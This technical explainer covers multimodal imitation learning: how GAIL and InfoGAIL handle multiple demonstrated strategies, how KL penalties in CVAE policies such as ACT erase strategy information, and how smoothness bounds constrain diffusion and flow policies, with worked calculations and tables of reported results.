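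Step 4 needs reinforcement learning because GAIL treats the simulator as a black box, so gradients cannot pass from the classifier through the simulator to the policy. Li and colleagues used trust region policy optimization, which limits how much each update can change the policy.

The reward changes as the policy changes. If the learner passes on the right more often than the experts do, the classifier associates right passes with the learner, which lowers the reward for them. Left passes then earn relatively more reward, but this affects the policy only if it sometimes passes on the left.

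### A code, and a network that predicts it

InfoGAIL draws a code $c$ from a fixed distribution $p(c)$ before each rollout, and the policy $\pi(a\mid s,c)$ receives that code at every step. But the policy could ignore the code and still satisfy the classifier. Li and colleagues therefore train a third network, $Q$, to predict the code from the learner's behavior, and they give the policy a bonus when the prediction is right. For a trajectory $\tau$, the average bonus is

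$$L_I(\pi,Q)=\mathbb E[\log Q(c\mid\tau)]+H(c)\;\le\; I(c;\tau).$$

The mutual information $I(c;\tau)$ measures how much a trajectory reveals about its code. With two equally likely codes, the entropy is $H(c)=\log 2\approx0.69$. If both codes lead to the same driving, the best $Q$ can do is assign 50% to each, and the bonus is zero. If one code always leads to passing on the left and the other to passing on the right, $Q$ can assign probability 1 to the correct code, and the bonus reaches 0.69.

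The full objective adds this bonus to GAIL's, with weight $\lambda_I$:

$$\min_{\pi,Q}\max_D\;\mathbb E_{E}[\log D(s,a)]+\mathbb E_\pi[\log(1-D(s,a))]-\lambda_I L_I(\pi,Q)-\lambda_H H(\pi).$$

To save computation, Li and colleagues gave $Q$ single state-action pairs instead of whole trajectories. Hausman, Chebotar and colleagues developed nearly the same method at the same time, calling the code an "intention", in *Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017).

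### Circles, then a car to pass

In the first test, an agent moved around a plane at constant speed, choosing its direction at each step based on its last five positions. The unlabeled demonstrations traced three kinds of circle. Li and colleagues used the same network for cloning, GAIL and InfoGAIL, with an input for one of three codes, but only InfoGAIL rewarded the agent for using the code. The cloned agent drifted away from the circles as its errors compounded. GAIL's agent moved in circles but didn't separate the three kinds. InfoGAIL's agent traced a different kind of circle for each code.

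The passing test used TORCS, a racing simulator. A human driver provided 80 demonstrations of 100 frames each. The policy received camera images, the car's velocity and damage, and the policy's last two actions. It controlled steering, acceleration and braking. InfoGAIL had two codes, each used half the time. Li and colleagues started training from a cloned policy and added a constant reward for every step the car survived.

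At first, cars with either code drove alike and often crashed, which Li and colleagues attribute to starting the policy from behavior cloning. The paths for the two codes then gradually separated. By the end, cars with one code passed on the left and cars with the other passed on the right, with a few exceptions.

The prediction network $Q$ also correctly classified 81.9% of the human driver's state-action pairs by passing side, compared with 50% by chance, 55.4% for k-means clustering and 90.8% for a supervised convolutional network. The 81.9% measures how well $Q$ separates the human's two strategies, not how often the learned car passes cleanly.

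In a similar test on a turn, the policy took the inside lane with one code and the outside lane with the other. Setting the code halfway between the two produced a path between the lanes, which Li and colleagues present as a sign of generalization. That path is harmless on an open road, but a path halfway between the two passing sides would run into the other car.

The paper also reports average driving distances of 1,227 for InfoGAIL, 914 for GAIL, 702 for cloning and 1,204 for the human. These figures come from a separate test in which the policies learned from 20 demonstrations of driving as fast as possible and none used a latent code. InfoGAIL's advantage came from changes to training, such as an extra reward for speed and the reuse of earlier rollouts, so it isn't evidence that latent codes help.

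### How GAIL joined two strategies

Without the bonus, GAIL's car passed on the right and then swung suddenly to the left once it was ahead. Li and colleagues attribute this to the classifier receiving only one state-action pair at a time. The policy therefore only has to match most of the expert's pairs, even if no expert drove the full trajectory it produces.

A small calculation shows why this can help. Each drive has two equal stretches, one alongside the other car and one beyond it. Half the experts stay left throughout, and the other half stay right. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the experts for two policies, ignoring the moment of crossing.

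| Policy | Single state-action pairs | Whole trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Always stays right | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| Passes right, then moves left half the time | 0.108 | 0.347 |

The policy that switches sides is closer to the experts when compared by single state-action pairs, because beyond the other car it spends half its time on each side, as they do. It is further from them when whole trajectories are compared, because half its drives are ones no expert made. Even if the policy spends 10% of all driving time crossing, the divergence between pairs rises only to about 0.15.

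Ke and colleagues prove a general inequality behind this example. Any f-divergence between average state-action distributions is no larger than the same divergence between trajectory distributions. A small divergence between state-action distributions therefore doesn't guarantee that the learner's trajectories resemble the expert's.

InfoGAIL's bonus doesn't rule out switching either. Under one code, the policy could pass on the left and then move right, and under the other it could do the reverse. If the camera shows whether the other car is ahead or behind, $Q$ could identify the code both before and after the switch, and the policy would earn almost the full bonus. Passes without a switch are still better under the objective, because the classifier can penalize the crossing. Li and colleagues claim only that codes "can alleviate this problem".

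Besides the bonus, the two cars may have differed in their training objective. Li and colleagues trained InfoGAIL with a Wasserstein objective, in which the classifier outputs a score instead of a probability, but describe the comparison car as trained on the original GAIL objective.

### Reports of averaging and reports of collapse

Li and colleagues write that GAIL tries to learn "an average policy", and Ke and colleagues cite them as evidence that GAIL interpolates between modes. *Robust Imitation of Diverse Behaviors* (Wang, Merel and colleagues, 2017) instead calls GAIL "inherently mode-seeking" and warns that it captures only a subset of behaviors. *Diverse Imitation Learning via Self-Organizing Generative Models* (Vahabpour, Wang and colleagues, 2022) also says that GAIL keeps only a subset, and cites Li and colleagues in support. Li and colleagues did not observe mode collapse in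 the passing test, though they mention it as a known problem of adversarial training.

Two surveys use "mode collapse" for different failures. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) uses it for a GAIL policy that "averages over diverse strategies", while *Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning* (2024) uses it for a model that captures only some of the modes.

Both outcomes occurred in the experiments. Wang and colleagues trained GAIL on 1,200 demonstrations from 60 policies that moved a two-legged walker at various speeds and in various styles. Hausman and colleagues used a robot arm with several targets and a walker with three behaviors. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Cloning for Stabilized Imitation Learning via ADMM*, used similar reaching tasks and a HalfCheetah that ran forward or backward.

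| Source | Demonstrated strategies | Result with GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Passing left or right | Passed right, then swung left |
| Wang and colleagues | Many walking speeds and styles | Meshed behaviors together, with much less diversity |
| Hausman and colleagues | Reaching 2 targets | Reached 1 |
| Hausman and colleagues | Reaching 4 targets | Reached 2 |
| Hausman and colleagues | Running forward, running backward, jumping | Only jumped |
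| Zhang and colleagues | Reaching 2 targets | Reached 1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Reaching 4 targets | Mostly reached 1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Running forward or backward | No recognizable mode |

Neither description of GAIL is right in general. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear collapse when GAIL trained an arm to reach for targets, but neither running direction stood out when it trained HalfCheetah. Wang and colleagues saw both blending and a loss of variety in a single experiment, though their evidence is a video rather than a measurement.

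In some cases, the collapse may also be less complete than it looks. Zhang and colleagues compared the states each method visited with the expert's, using the earth mover's distance, which measures how far one distribution would have to move to become the other. With four targets, GAIL's distance from the expert was 0.41, while their own method, which visited all four, had a distance of 0.40. The difference looks much bigger in the plots of visited positions.

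### What could produce each result

A restricted policy class doesn't explain averaging in GAIL the way it does in cloning. Li and colleagues used Gaussian policies with a fixed standard deviation. In the earlier obstacle problem, with experts aiming for −1 and +1, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.22 for a Gaussian that copies one side, 0.26 for a broad Gaussian aimed at the middle, and 0.67 for a narrow one aimed at the middle. GAIL's objective therefore favors copying one side in this case, although in the three-action choice it could favor a blend close enough to the experts.

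The fixed standard deviation also makes the entropy term constant, so that term couldn't encourage Li and colleagues' policies to keep more than one strategy.

Starting from a cloned policy is a more likely cause of averaging. Suppose GAIL starts with the narrow Gaussian centered on the middle of the obstacle and has the best possible classifier. The classifier correctly labels nearly all the policy's actions as the learner's, so about 95% of them get a reward below 0.05. An action three standard deviations to either side gets about 2, but the policy samples actions at least that far out only 0.3% of the time. Because it so rarely samples these higher rewards, the policy could stay in the middle for many updates, even though its objective favors either side.

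GAIL's other common reward, $\log D$, isn't flat here. It rises from about −12.5 in the middle to −3.2 at two standard deviations, so the policy has a clear direction to move in. Hausman and colleagues ran into the flat-reward problem in practice when their classifier became too accurate. All the policy's actions received the same reward, and training stalled. They found that adding noise to the classifier's inputs helped most.

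None of these papers varied only the starting policy, so nobody has confirmed that cloning causes the averaging. Li and colleagues observed that early cars crashed because of their cloned starting policy, which is consistent with that explanation.

A policy trained by classifying single pairs can join two strategies, but doesn't always do so. Hausman and colleagues also used shuffled single pairs, yet their GAIL policies settled on a subset of the targets. The time it takes to switch may explain the difference. A car can change sides quickly on an open road, but an arm that visits two targets in one episode has to spend time on movements that no expert made.

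Reinforcement learning can also narrow behavior without a classifier. *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering* (2026) includes a test with four equally rewarded targets at equal distances from the start. One method for adapting a policy by reinforcement learning immediately collapsed to a single target, and another kept only some of the targets. The paper's own method, which limits how far the policy can adapt, also collapsed to one target when the limit was loose. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes such collapse to the usual goal of maximizing average reward, which does not favor keeping several equally good outcomes over keeping one.

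GAIL's classifier should counteract this by lowering the reward for behavior that the learner produces more often than the demonstrators do. That works only if the classifier keeps up with changes in the policy and the policy still tries the neglected strategy. Training can also fail outright, even with only one strategy to imitate. Zhang and colleagues found that GAIL tended to fail on a simulated hopper at learning rates of 0.001 and above.

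### Giving the classifier the strategy as well

Wang and colleagues fix both faults by changing what the classifier receives. An encoder network first reads a whole demonstration and summarizes it as a list of numbers, $z$. The policy then tries to reproduce that demonstration given $z$, and the classifier $D(s,a\mid z)$ judges whether a pair fits it. With the best possible classifier and an accurate encoder, the policy minimizes, up to constants,

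$$\int p(z)\;\mathrm{JS}\big(p(\cdot\mid z),\,q(\cdot\mid z)\big)\,dz,$$

where $p(\cdot\mid z)$ and $q(\cdot\mid z)$ are the expert's and learner's distributions for that summary. If $z$ makes clear which strategy the expert used, each $p(\cdot\mid z)$ has only one mode, and the policy never has to choose between blending and dropping.

The conditional classifier also penalizes combining strategies in one trajectory. When the code $z$ comes from a demonstration of a right-hand pass, moving to the left afterward doesn't match the demonstration and earns little reward. InfoGAIL's classifier can't make this comparison because it doesn't receive the code.

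On the walker, training with this classifier matched the demonstrated speeds more closely than the encoder's cloned policy did. It also made a simulated humanoid fall much less often. But when Vahabpour and colleagues ran the method on Ant, a four-legged robot that walked forward or backward, it scored −385, compared with 1,069 for the expert.

### Codes that don't match the strategies

InfoGAIL needs the number of latent codes and their frequencies in advance. Li and colleagues used two equally likely codes for the two passing sides, which suits demonstrations split evenly between them. If one side is more common in the demonstrations, the objective can favor the wrong grouping of the demonstrations.

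Suppose 50% of drivers pass on the right close to the other car, 40% pass on the right with a wide gap, and 10% pass on the left. The table compares three ways to use two codes, each used half the time, assuming that $Q$ can always distinguish the codes.

| Code 1 | Code 2 | Jensen–Shannon from experts | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| All right passes | All left passes | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| Close right passes | Wide right passes | 0.04 | 0.69 |
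| Close right passes | 80% wide right, 20% left | 0 | 0.69 |

The grouping a person would want, right and left, has the highest divergence because it makes left passes five times too common. The best grouping under the objective puts two strategies under one code. A Gaussian policy can't keep both for the same code and state, so it may drop the left passes and end up with the grouping in the middle row, where the codes only divide up the right passes.

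In *Ess-InfoGAIL*, Fu, Tang and colleagues (2023) tested unbalanced demonstrations on a robot arm with six targets. They measured the match between codes and targets with normalized mutual information, which ranges from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. When the most common target had up to 20 times as many samples as the rarest, InfoGAIL scored 0.328. At 200 times, it scored 0.291.

The drop is small, so imbalance can't account for all of InfoGAIL's poor performance on this task. InfoGAIL scored only 0.329 even with two targets, at an imbalance of 100. The comparison has no balanced case, so it doesn't show how well InfoGAIL would have done without imbalance.

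Ess-InfoGAIL learns how often to use each code and uses labels for 0.5% to 2% of the data. It scored 0.704 at an imbalance of 20 and 0.625 at 200. The labels seem to matter more than the learned frequencies. The table gives averages over the paper's five tasks.

| Method | Learned code frequencies | Labels | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoGAIL | No | None | 0.571 |
| Elastic-InfoGAIL | Yes | None | 0.570 |
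| Ess-InfoGAIL with fixed frequencies | No | A few | 0.747 |
| Ess-InfoGAIL | Yes | A few | 0.786 |

On average, learning the frequencies made no difference without labels and a small difference with them. These versions also differ in other parts of their training, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of either change. Ess-InfoGAIL still needs the number of strategies in advance and some labeled examples of each.

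Having more codes than strategies isn't necessarily harmful. When Hausman and colleagues gave an arm two codes but only one target, it learned a different route to the target for each code. The bonus rewards any recognizable difference in behavior between codes, whether or not the experts used two strategies.

Hausman and colleagues also tried a continuous code, which doesn't require choosing the number of strategies in advance. With this code, the policy separated two targets, but when there were four, it reached only two. With a code that had four fixed values, it reached all four. They suggest watching the error of the network that predicts the code. If this error stays high or rises, different codes are probably producing the same behavior, and a larger bonus may help.

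InfoGAIL's performance also depends on how training introduces the codes. Vahabpour and colleagues repeated the circle test over 1,000 steps, each worth up to one point. The expert scored 998 and InfoGAIL scored 766. On the task of making Ant walk forward or backward, the expert scored 1,069 and InfoGAIL scored 221.

However, Vahabpour and colleagues first trained InfoGAIL's policy by cloning, with a random code attached to each demonstration. Because these codes carried no information about the strategy, the policy learned to ignore them and average the actions. The bonus then had to reverse this, so the comparison may understate how well InfoGAIL can do with a better initial policy.

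Their own method avoids the problem by trying several codes for each demonstration and training on the one with which the policy already best predicts the actions. Small initial differences between codes then grow, as they do between traveler types in expectation-maximization. Combined with GAIL, the method scored 986 on the circles and 1,101 on Ant. Codes learned during cloning can also fail. Datres and colleagues tested a cloned policy with learned discrete codes, and it sometimes collapsed completely.

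Vahabpour and colleagues found that cloning with these codes usually scored slightly higher alone than with GAIL, but that adding GAIL made the policy more robust. They trained the Ant robot to walk in six directions, then changed the code partway through a walk, which no demonstration had shown. The robot trained by cloning alone often fell over on sharp turns, while the one trained with GAIL added managed all six directions.

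### Later adversarial methods

Recent work on simulated characters and robots keeps InfoGAIL's basic design but replaces the short list of codes with a continuous range. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) builds on Adversarial Skill Embeddings (ASE), which draws each code from the surface of a high-dimensional sphere. The policy gets one reward when a classifier classifies its movement as recorded motion and another when a second network can recover the code.

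With a continuous code, there is no need to choose the number of strategies, but the classifier and the network that recovers the code still receive only short pieces of behavior, here two successive states. Neither reward requires a complete movement to match any one recording.

Collapse also remains a problem. *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (2025), a review, warns that an adversarial policy may settle on a few trajectories that reliably fool the classifier. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) notes that researchers observed collapse in ASE even with its code bonus. CALM, a later method, reduced collapse by using a motion encoder and also giving the encoded motion to the classifier, much as Wang and colleagues had done in 2017.

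The bonus is also used outside adversarial imitation. *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* (2026) starts from a generative policy that already follows different strategies depending on the random noise from which it produces actions. The method learns a code that selects among these strategies, then adds a mutual-information bonus to the task reward so that further reinforcement learning doesn't eliminate all but one.

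## Navigation and tissue grasping with known strategies

InfoGAIL gives the policy a bonus for making its latent code informative. Training for one common family of cloned policies instead penalizes a latent code for carrying information about the demonstrated action. Datres and colleagues studied how this penalty affects the strategies in the data. They also compared these policies with regression, diffusion and flow matching on tasks where they knew every valid strategy in advance.

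### Four tasks with 2 to 16 routes

Each navigation task takes place in a unit square with obstacles. The 1,000 demonstrated paths are divided evenly among the routes:

- Circle has two circular routes around obstacles.
- Sequential has two either-or choices in a row, which makes four routes.
- Radial has sixteen goals spaced evenly around a common start, with obstacles between neighboring directions.
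- Corridor has sixteen passages between fifteen obstacles, all leading from the same start to the same endpoint.

The policy receives one small image of the starting layout and predicts all 60 positions of the path at once. This prevents it from correcting its course partway, but also from switching plans between steps, as some cloned policies do. A path succeeds if it hits no obstacle, ends within 0.1 of a valid endpoint and is at least 80% as long as the average demonstration.

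The comparison included one regression policy and seven generative ones. Two turn random noise directly into a path, one by diffusion and one by flow matching, in which a network learns the velocity that carries each noise sample to an action. The other five draw a latent code and decode it into a path. They differ mainly in how they keep the codes used in training similar to those drawn when the policy acts. One penalizes the code of each demonstration separately. Two compare all the codes in a batch with the intended distribution, one by MMD distance and the other by Sinkhorn distance. One uses a fixed list of codes, and one learns the distribution of codes by flow matching.

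In the table, coverage is the share of routes that the policy completed successfully at least once.

| Policy | Circle, success | Sequential, success | Radial, success (coverage) | Corridor, success (coverage) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0% | 0% | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| Code, penalized separately | 96% | 94% | 48% (100%) | 47% (94%) |
| Codes matched together, MMD | 92% | 94% | 34% (100%) | 40% (98%) |
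| Codes matched together, Sinkhorn | 88% | 93% | 47% (100%) | 43% (99%) |
| Fixed list of codes | 57% | 67% | 52% (99%) | 52% (94%) |
| Code drawn by flow matching | 100% | 96% | 46% (99%) | 48% (99%) |
| Flow matching on actions | 94% | 91% | 49% (99%) | 44% (98%) |
| Diffusion on actions | 100% | 89% | 44% (97%) | 41% (95%) |

Regression predicted a path between the routes on all four tasks and never succeeded. Datres and colleagues use average absolute error, not squared error, to measure how well a model reproduces a path, but this doesn't prevent averaging when the data are balanced. If half the paths pass at −1 and half at +1, every position between them has the same expected absolute error. With an uneven split, the best single position would be the one the majority chose.

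The generative policies found nearly all the routes on the two 16-route tasks, but about half or more of their paths failed. Datres and colleagues report success rates of 37% to 52% in their text, although their full results go as low as 34%. Coverage can still be high because a route counts as covered after one success. A policy that succeeds on half of 200 attempted paths averages about six successes per route.

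These tasks are also harder for reasons unrelated to choosing a route. They have only about 62 demonstrations of each route, compared with 500 on Circle, and more obstacles to hit. Paths that blend two routes therefore can't explain all of the low scores.

### Two safe places to grasp

The robot experiment used a task from abdominal surgery, where assistants often have to move the small bowel out of the way. A robot had to grasp a piece of bowel in a model abdomen and pull it aside without grasping a marked region, which stood for a tumor or other delicate tissue. The robot could safely grasp the bowel on either side of that region, and Datres and colleagues recorded 45 demonstrations for each side.

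The policy received the position of the instrument's tip and the state of its gripper. It predicted ten movements, carried out the first two and then predicted again. Each policy had 20 trials. The last column shows how evenly the policy used the two sides, from 0 (always the same side) to 1 (an equal split).

| Policy | Successes | Grasps of the marked region | Use of both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
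| Regression | 0 of 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Flow matching on actions | 19 of 20 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Code, penalized separately | 17 of 20 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Codes matched together, Sinkhorn | 17 of 20 | 2 | 0 |
| Code drawn by flow matching | 16 of 20 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Codes matched together, MMD | 13 of 20 | 3 | 0.98 |

The regression policy grasped the marked region every time, and frequent replanning did not prevent this. In the driving example, a small drift to one side could lead a cloned policy around the obstacle, but here the policy kept heading for the middle.

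The demonstrations were balanced between the two sides, but the Sinkhorn policy collapsed to one. It still succeeded in 85% of trials, the same rate as the policy whose codes were penalized separately, which used both sides. The MMD policy divided its grasps almost evenly between the sides but succeeded less often than the Sinkhorn policy. For this task, success depended far more on staying close to either demonstrated strategy than on using both.

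Twenty trials are too few to rank the generative policies. A score of 17 out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate from about 62% to 97%. But the difference between regression and all the others is much too large to be due to chance.

### How the penalty erases the strategy

The policy with separately penalized codes is a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE). During training, an encoder maps the demonstrated action $a$ and the observation $s$ to a Gaussian distribution $q(z\mid a,s)$ over codes. A decoder learns to reproduce the action from the observation and a code $z$ drawn from that distribution.

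When the policy acts, it has no demonstration to encode. It draws $z$ from a prior $p(z\mid s)$ instead, often a standard normal distribution. Training has to keep the encoder's codes close to the prior, or the decoder will receive codes unlike any it has learned to use. The loss therefore has two terms:

$$\text{reconstruction error}\;+\;\beta\;\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}(q(z\mid a,s)\,\|\,p(z\mid s))\big].$$

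The second term does more than its purpose requires, because it splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}(q(z\mid a,s)\,\|\,p(z\mid s))\big]=I(A;Z\mid S)+\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}(q(z\mid s)\,\|\,p(z\mid s))\big].$$

$q(z\mid s)$ is the distribution of codes averaged over all the demonstrations for that observation. The last term measures how far this average is from the prior, which is the distance that matters when the policy acts. The mutual information $I(A;Z\mid S)$ is the information the code carries about the action beyond what the observation provides. A decoder needs this information to produce a leftward action when the demonstration went left, but the penalty increases with every bit of it.

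The minimum it needs is easy to work out. If $K$ modes are equally likely, the observation leaves an uncertainty of $\log K$ nats about which one the demonstrator used. The decoder gets everything else it knows about the demonstration from the code. If it always reproduces the right mode, the code must identify that mode and so carry at least $\log K$ nats. If the decoder may choose the wrong mode with probability $\rho$, a standard result called Fano's inequality lowers the requirement to

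$$\log K-\big[-\rho\log\rho-(1-\rho)\log(1-\rho)\big]-\rho\log(K-1).$$

For two modes, this means 0.69 nats with no errors and 0.37 nats with 10% errors. The corresponding values are 1.39 and 0.95 nats for four modes, and 2.77 and 2.18 nats for sixteen, respectively.

The penalty also limits how much information the code can carry. A network can always ignore the code, which makes the penalty zero and leaves some reconstruction error $C$. The best possible solution therefore has a total loss of at most $C$. Since reconstruction error is never negative, the penalty times its weight $\beta$ is also at most $C$ in that solution, so the information in the code is at most $C/\beta$.

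On Circle, a network that ignores the code has an error of 0.459, so reproducing the right mode 90% of the time is impossible once $\beta$ exceeds $0.459/0.368\approx1.25$. On Sequential, the limit on $\beta$ is 0.365. Datres and colleagues trained policies with a range of $\beta$ values and found that the strategies disappeared at values well below these limits.

| Task | $\beta$ | Penalty before weighting, nats | Wrong mode | Success |
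|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0.001 | 2.63 | 0% | 76.6% |
| Circle | 0.01 | 1.25 | 0.1% | 96.5% |
| Circle | 0.1 | 0.67 | 5% | 90.1% |
| Circle | 0.31 | 0.11 | 31% | 17.4% |
| Circle | 0.62 and above | 0 | about 50% | 0% |
| Sequential | 0.001 | 6.32 | 0% | 91.8% |
| Sequential | 0.01 | 1.44 | 4% | 93.8% |
| Sequential | 0.02 | 0.89 | 22% | 72.8% |
| Sequential | 0.04 and above | 0 | about 75% | 0% |

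The early collapse makes sense if we compare how much an informative code reduces reconstruction error with the nats it uses, weighted by $\beta$. On Circle, with $\beta=0.1$, the code used 0.667 nats and lowered the error from 0.459 to 0.292, a drop of 0.167. Such a code lowers the total loss only if $\beta$ is below $0.167/0.667=0.25$. On Sequential, a code using 1.44 nats lowered the error by only 0.040, so the break-even $\beta$ is 0.0275. Datres and colleagues recommend starting at half the break-even value.

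A code reduces the loss only slightly when the routes lie close together, because a path between them is then close to all of them. Hitting an obstacle is just as bad when the routes are close as when they are far apart, but the loss includes only distances. Training can therefore discard the code where even a small blend of two routes causes a crash.

Too weak a penalty causes a different problem. With $\beta=0.001$ on Circle, the code identified the route perfectly, but success was 20 percentage points lower than with $\beta=0.01$. The encoder's codes had probably moved away from the prior, so the policy sometimes drew codes that the decoder had rarely or never been trained on.

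### Matching the codes together

The MMD and Sinkhorn policies do not penalize information in the codes, because they compare only the average distribution of codes with the prior. Suppose the prior is a standard normal distribution, and every left-hand demonstration gets a negative code and every right-hand one a positive code. If the demonstrations are evenly split, the combined distribution of codes can match the prior exactly. The penalty on the average is then zero, although the sign of the code identifies the strategy. A penalty on each demonstration would be at least $\log 2$, because each half has twice the prior's density on its own side.

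This removes the pressure to discard information about the strategy, but it gives weaker control over individual codes. Datres and colleagues measured the difference by comparing paths decoded from the encoder's codes with paths decoded from codes drawn from the prior. Averaged over the four tasks, the share of valid paths fell from 72% with the encoder's codes to 57% with the prior's for the MMD policy. It fell much less for the separately penalized policy, from 65% to 61%.

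On the 16-route tasks, the MMD policy lost 21 percentage points. It lost 57 when Datres and colleagues removed dropout, the noise added to the codes, and the extra terms that controlled the codes' spread, so the training procedure matters as much on these tasks as the choice of penalty.

The encoder results also help explain the low scores on the 16-route tasks. Even when the decoder received a code made from the demonstrated path, it often produced an invalid path. Some of the failures must therefore come from reproducing a known route too inaccurately rather than from choosing a route.

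### Why a smooth map leaves samples in the gap

Diffusion and flow policies have no encoder and no such penalty. If the observation is fixed and sampling adds no further randomness, each policy is a function that turns a noise sample $u$ into an action. Its steepness $L$ (the Lipschitz constant) is the most the action can change per unit change in the noise.

Suppose two modes are a distance $\Delta$ apart. A noise sample that leads to the left mode and one that leads to the right mode must then differ by at least $\Delta/L$, because a smaller change in the noise can't move the action that far. A strip of noise between these two sets leads to neither mode. Gaussian noise has positive density everywhere, so some samples fall in that strip, and the policy maps them to actions between the modes. A steeper function makes the strip narrower but can't remove it.

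In the driving example, the gap is the obstacle, which spans −0.5 to 0.5, so $\Delta=1$. If the policy goes left and right equally often, the smallest possible share of samples in the obstacle is $2\Phi(\Delta/2L)-1$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

| Steepness $L$ | Smallest share that hits the obstacle |
|---|---|
| 1 | 38% |
| 4 | 9.9% |
| 10 | 4.0% |
| 40 | 1.0% |

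A policy can also avoid the obstacle by sending almost every car to the same side. With $L=4$, if the strip lies around $u=2$, where noise samples are rare, only 1.4% of cars hit the obstacle, but about 97% go left and fewer than 2% go right. Limited steepness can therefore cause either averaging or collapse, depending on where the strip lies.

Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, proved an earlier result of this kind for generative models in general. For two equally common Gaussian groups, their lower bound on the steepness of an exact fit grows exponentially with the square of the distance between the groups. For the drivers, who aim for −1 and +1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the bound is about 54,000. Almost all of that steepness is needed only to match how rarely the experts drive through the very center,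 so a policy can be much less steep if a few more collisions are acceptable.

Salmona and colleagues also found that diffusion models generated separate modes well even though the network inside them stayed fairly smooth. This is consistent with the bound, because a diffusion model applies its network many times. If each of ten steps doubles the distance between two nearby samples, the ten steps together multiply it by 1,024. Datres and colleagues apply their bound to the whole procedure.

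Their bound extends the argument to many modes. The number of modes that each receive more than a chosen share of the samples is at most one plus a constant times the steepness divided by the distance between modes. The constant depends on the chosen share and is about 545 for a share of 1%. This makes the bound very loose, since it allows hundreds of modes even when the function is only as steep as the distance between them.

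A second result is more useful because it includes the gap. Under this result, steepness times the share of samples in the gap must grow in proportion to the number of extra modes and the distance between them. If each mode has more than 1% of the samples and the gap has no more than 1%, the steepness must be at least 20 times the distance between modes for sixteen modes, but only 1.3 times for two.

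### Measured steepness and gaps

To test this, Datres and colleagues took pairs of noise samples that led to different routes and moved in a straight line from one sample to the other in 100 equal steps. They recorded how abruptly the path changed from the first route to the second (its steepness) and what share of the points along the line gave invalid paths. The table shows steepness relative to the distance between routes.

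| Task | Flow: steepness | Flow: invalid share | Diffusion: steepness | Diffusion: invalid share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 7.9 | 0% | 7.7 | 0% |
| Sequential | 17.7 | 0.1% | 20.6 | 0.05% |
| Radial | 2.6 | 53% | 3.5 | 55% |
| Corridor | 1.7 | 59% | 2.1 | 58% |

The paper's text gives lower invalid shares for the flow policy, 46% on Radial and 55% on Corridor, but the pattern is the same. On the two easier tasks, both policies jump from one route to another and almost never produce a path in between. On the 16-route tasks, they change gradually, and more than half the points on the line give invalid paths.

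The steepness values are minimums, since a finer search might find a sharper change. On Circle, the change happened within a single step, the smallest the test could detect. The test deliberately searches between routes, so the invalid share isn't a failure rate. Ordinary samples from the flow policy failed 51% of the time on Radial and 56% on Corridor.

The measurements fit the theory, but they don't show that smoothness caused the failures. Radial and Corridor differ from the other tasks in their number of routes, obstacles and amount of data per route, as well as in how steep the trained policies were. Policies with latent codes did about equally badly on these two tasks, but that doesn't settle the question, because the bound also applies to a decoder that turns Gaussian codes into paths. An experiment that changed only the steepness on one task would be more informative.

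### The default penalty of 10 in ACT

*Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023) introduced Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT), a widely used policy for two-armed robots. ACT is a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE) because people can perform the same task in different ways from the same observation. The paper states that "higher β will result in less information transmitted in z", where $z$ is the latent variable and $\beta$ is the weight on the KL divergence term in the training loss. Its released training command nevertheless sets $\beta$ to 10, and RoboVerse, a robot-learning toolkit, uses the same value in its own ACT script.

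Datres and colleagues conclude that a weight of 10 probably produces policies with only one mode. In their tests, the code lost all information about the route at much lower weights, from 0.62 upward on Circle and from 0.04 upward on Sequential. But they didn't train ACT, and a weight doesn't carry over directly between models because its effect depends on the size of the reconstruction error and on whether the loss sums or averages the errors.

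For ACT, these details make the penalty even stronger. Kang (2026) points out in *The Latent That Never Was* that ACT averages the error over 1,400 numbers (100 future actions for 14 joints) but sums the penalty over the code's 32 dimensions. If ACT summed the errors too, the equivalent weight would be 14,000. The average error in Kang's trained models was about 0.09, so the ceiling $C/\beta$ is about $0.09/10=0.009$ nats, while telling two equally common strategies apart takes 0.69 nats.

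Kang then measured the code directly on ACT's two simulated tasks, handing over a cube and inserting a peg. At the default weight, no dimension of the code varied noticeably with the demonstration. Replacing the encoder's code with zero hardly changed the reconstruction error. The cube policy succeeded about equally often whether it was trained with the encoder's output (74.4%), random noise in its place (74.0%) or neither (74.2%).

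Lowering the weight to 0.001 didn't make the code informative on the cube task, even though the ceiling there is about 90 nats, so the penalty's ceiling can't be the whole explanation. To make sure there was something to encode, Kang generated new demonstrations in which a coin flip decided between a high and a low handover, and the first observations didn't reveal which. At 0.001 the code still barely helped the decoder. With no penalty, a classifier could identify the choice from the code every time, and using the code cut the early reconstruction error by 72%.

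When ACT acts, it sets $z$ to zero, the center of the prior, instead of sampling a code, as Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation* also describes. The same observation then always leads to the same action chunk, so ACT wouldn't have two strategies even if the code were informative. If the high and low handovers have codes on opposite sides of zero, a smooth decoder may well produce a handover between the two.

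In the coin-flip test with a penalty weight of 0.00001, the code reduced the early reconstruction error by 76% to 83%, yet the policies succeeded less often than policies trained without an encoder. The decoder had learned to rely on a code that it no longer received. Making ACT multimodal would therefore require sampling the code as well as reducing the penalty.

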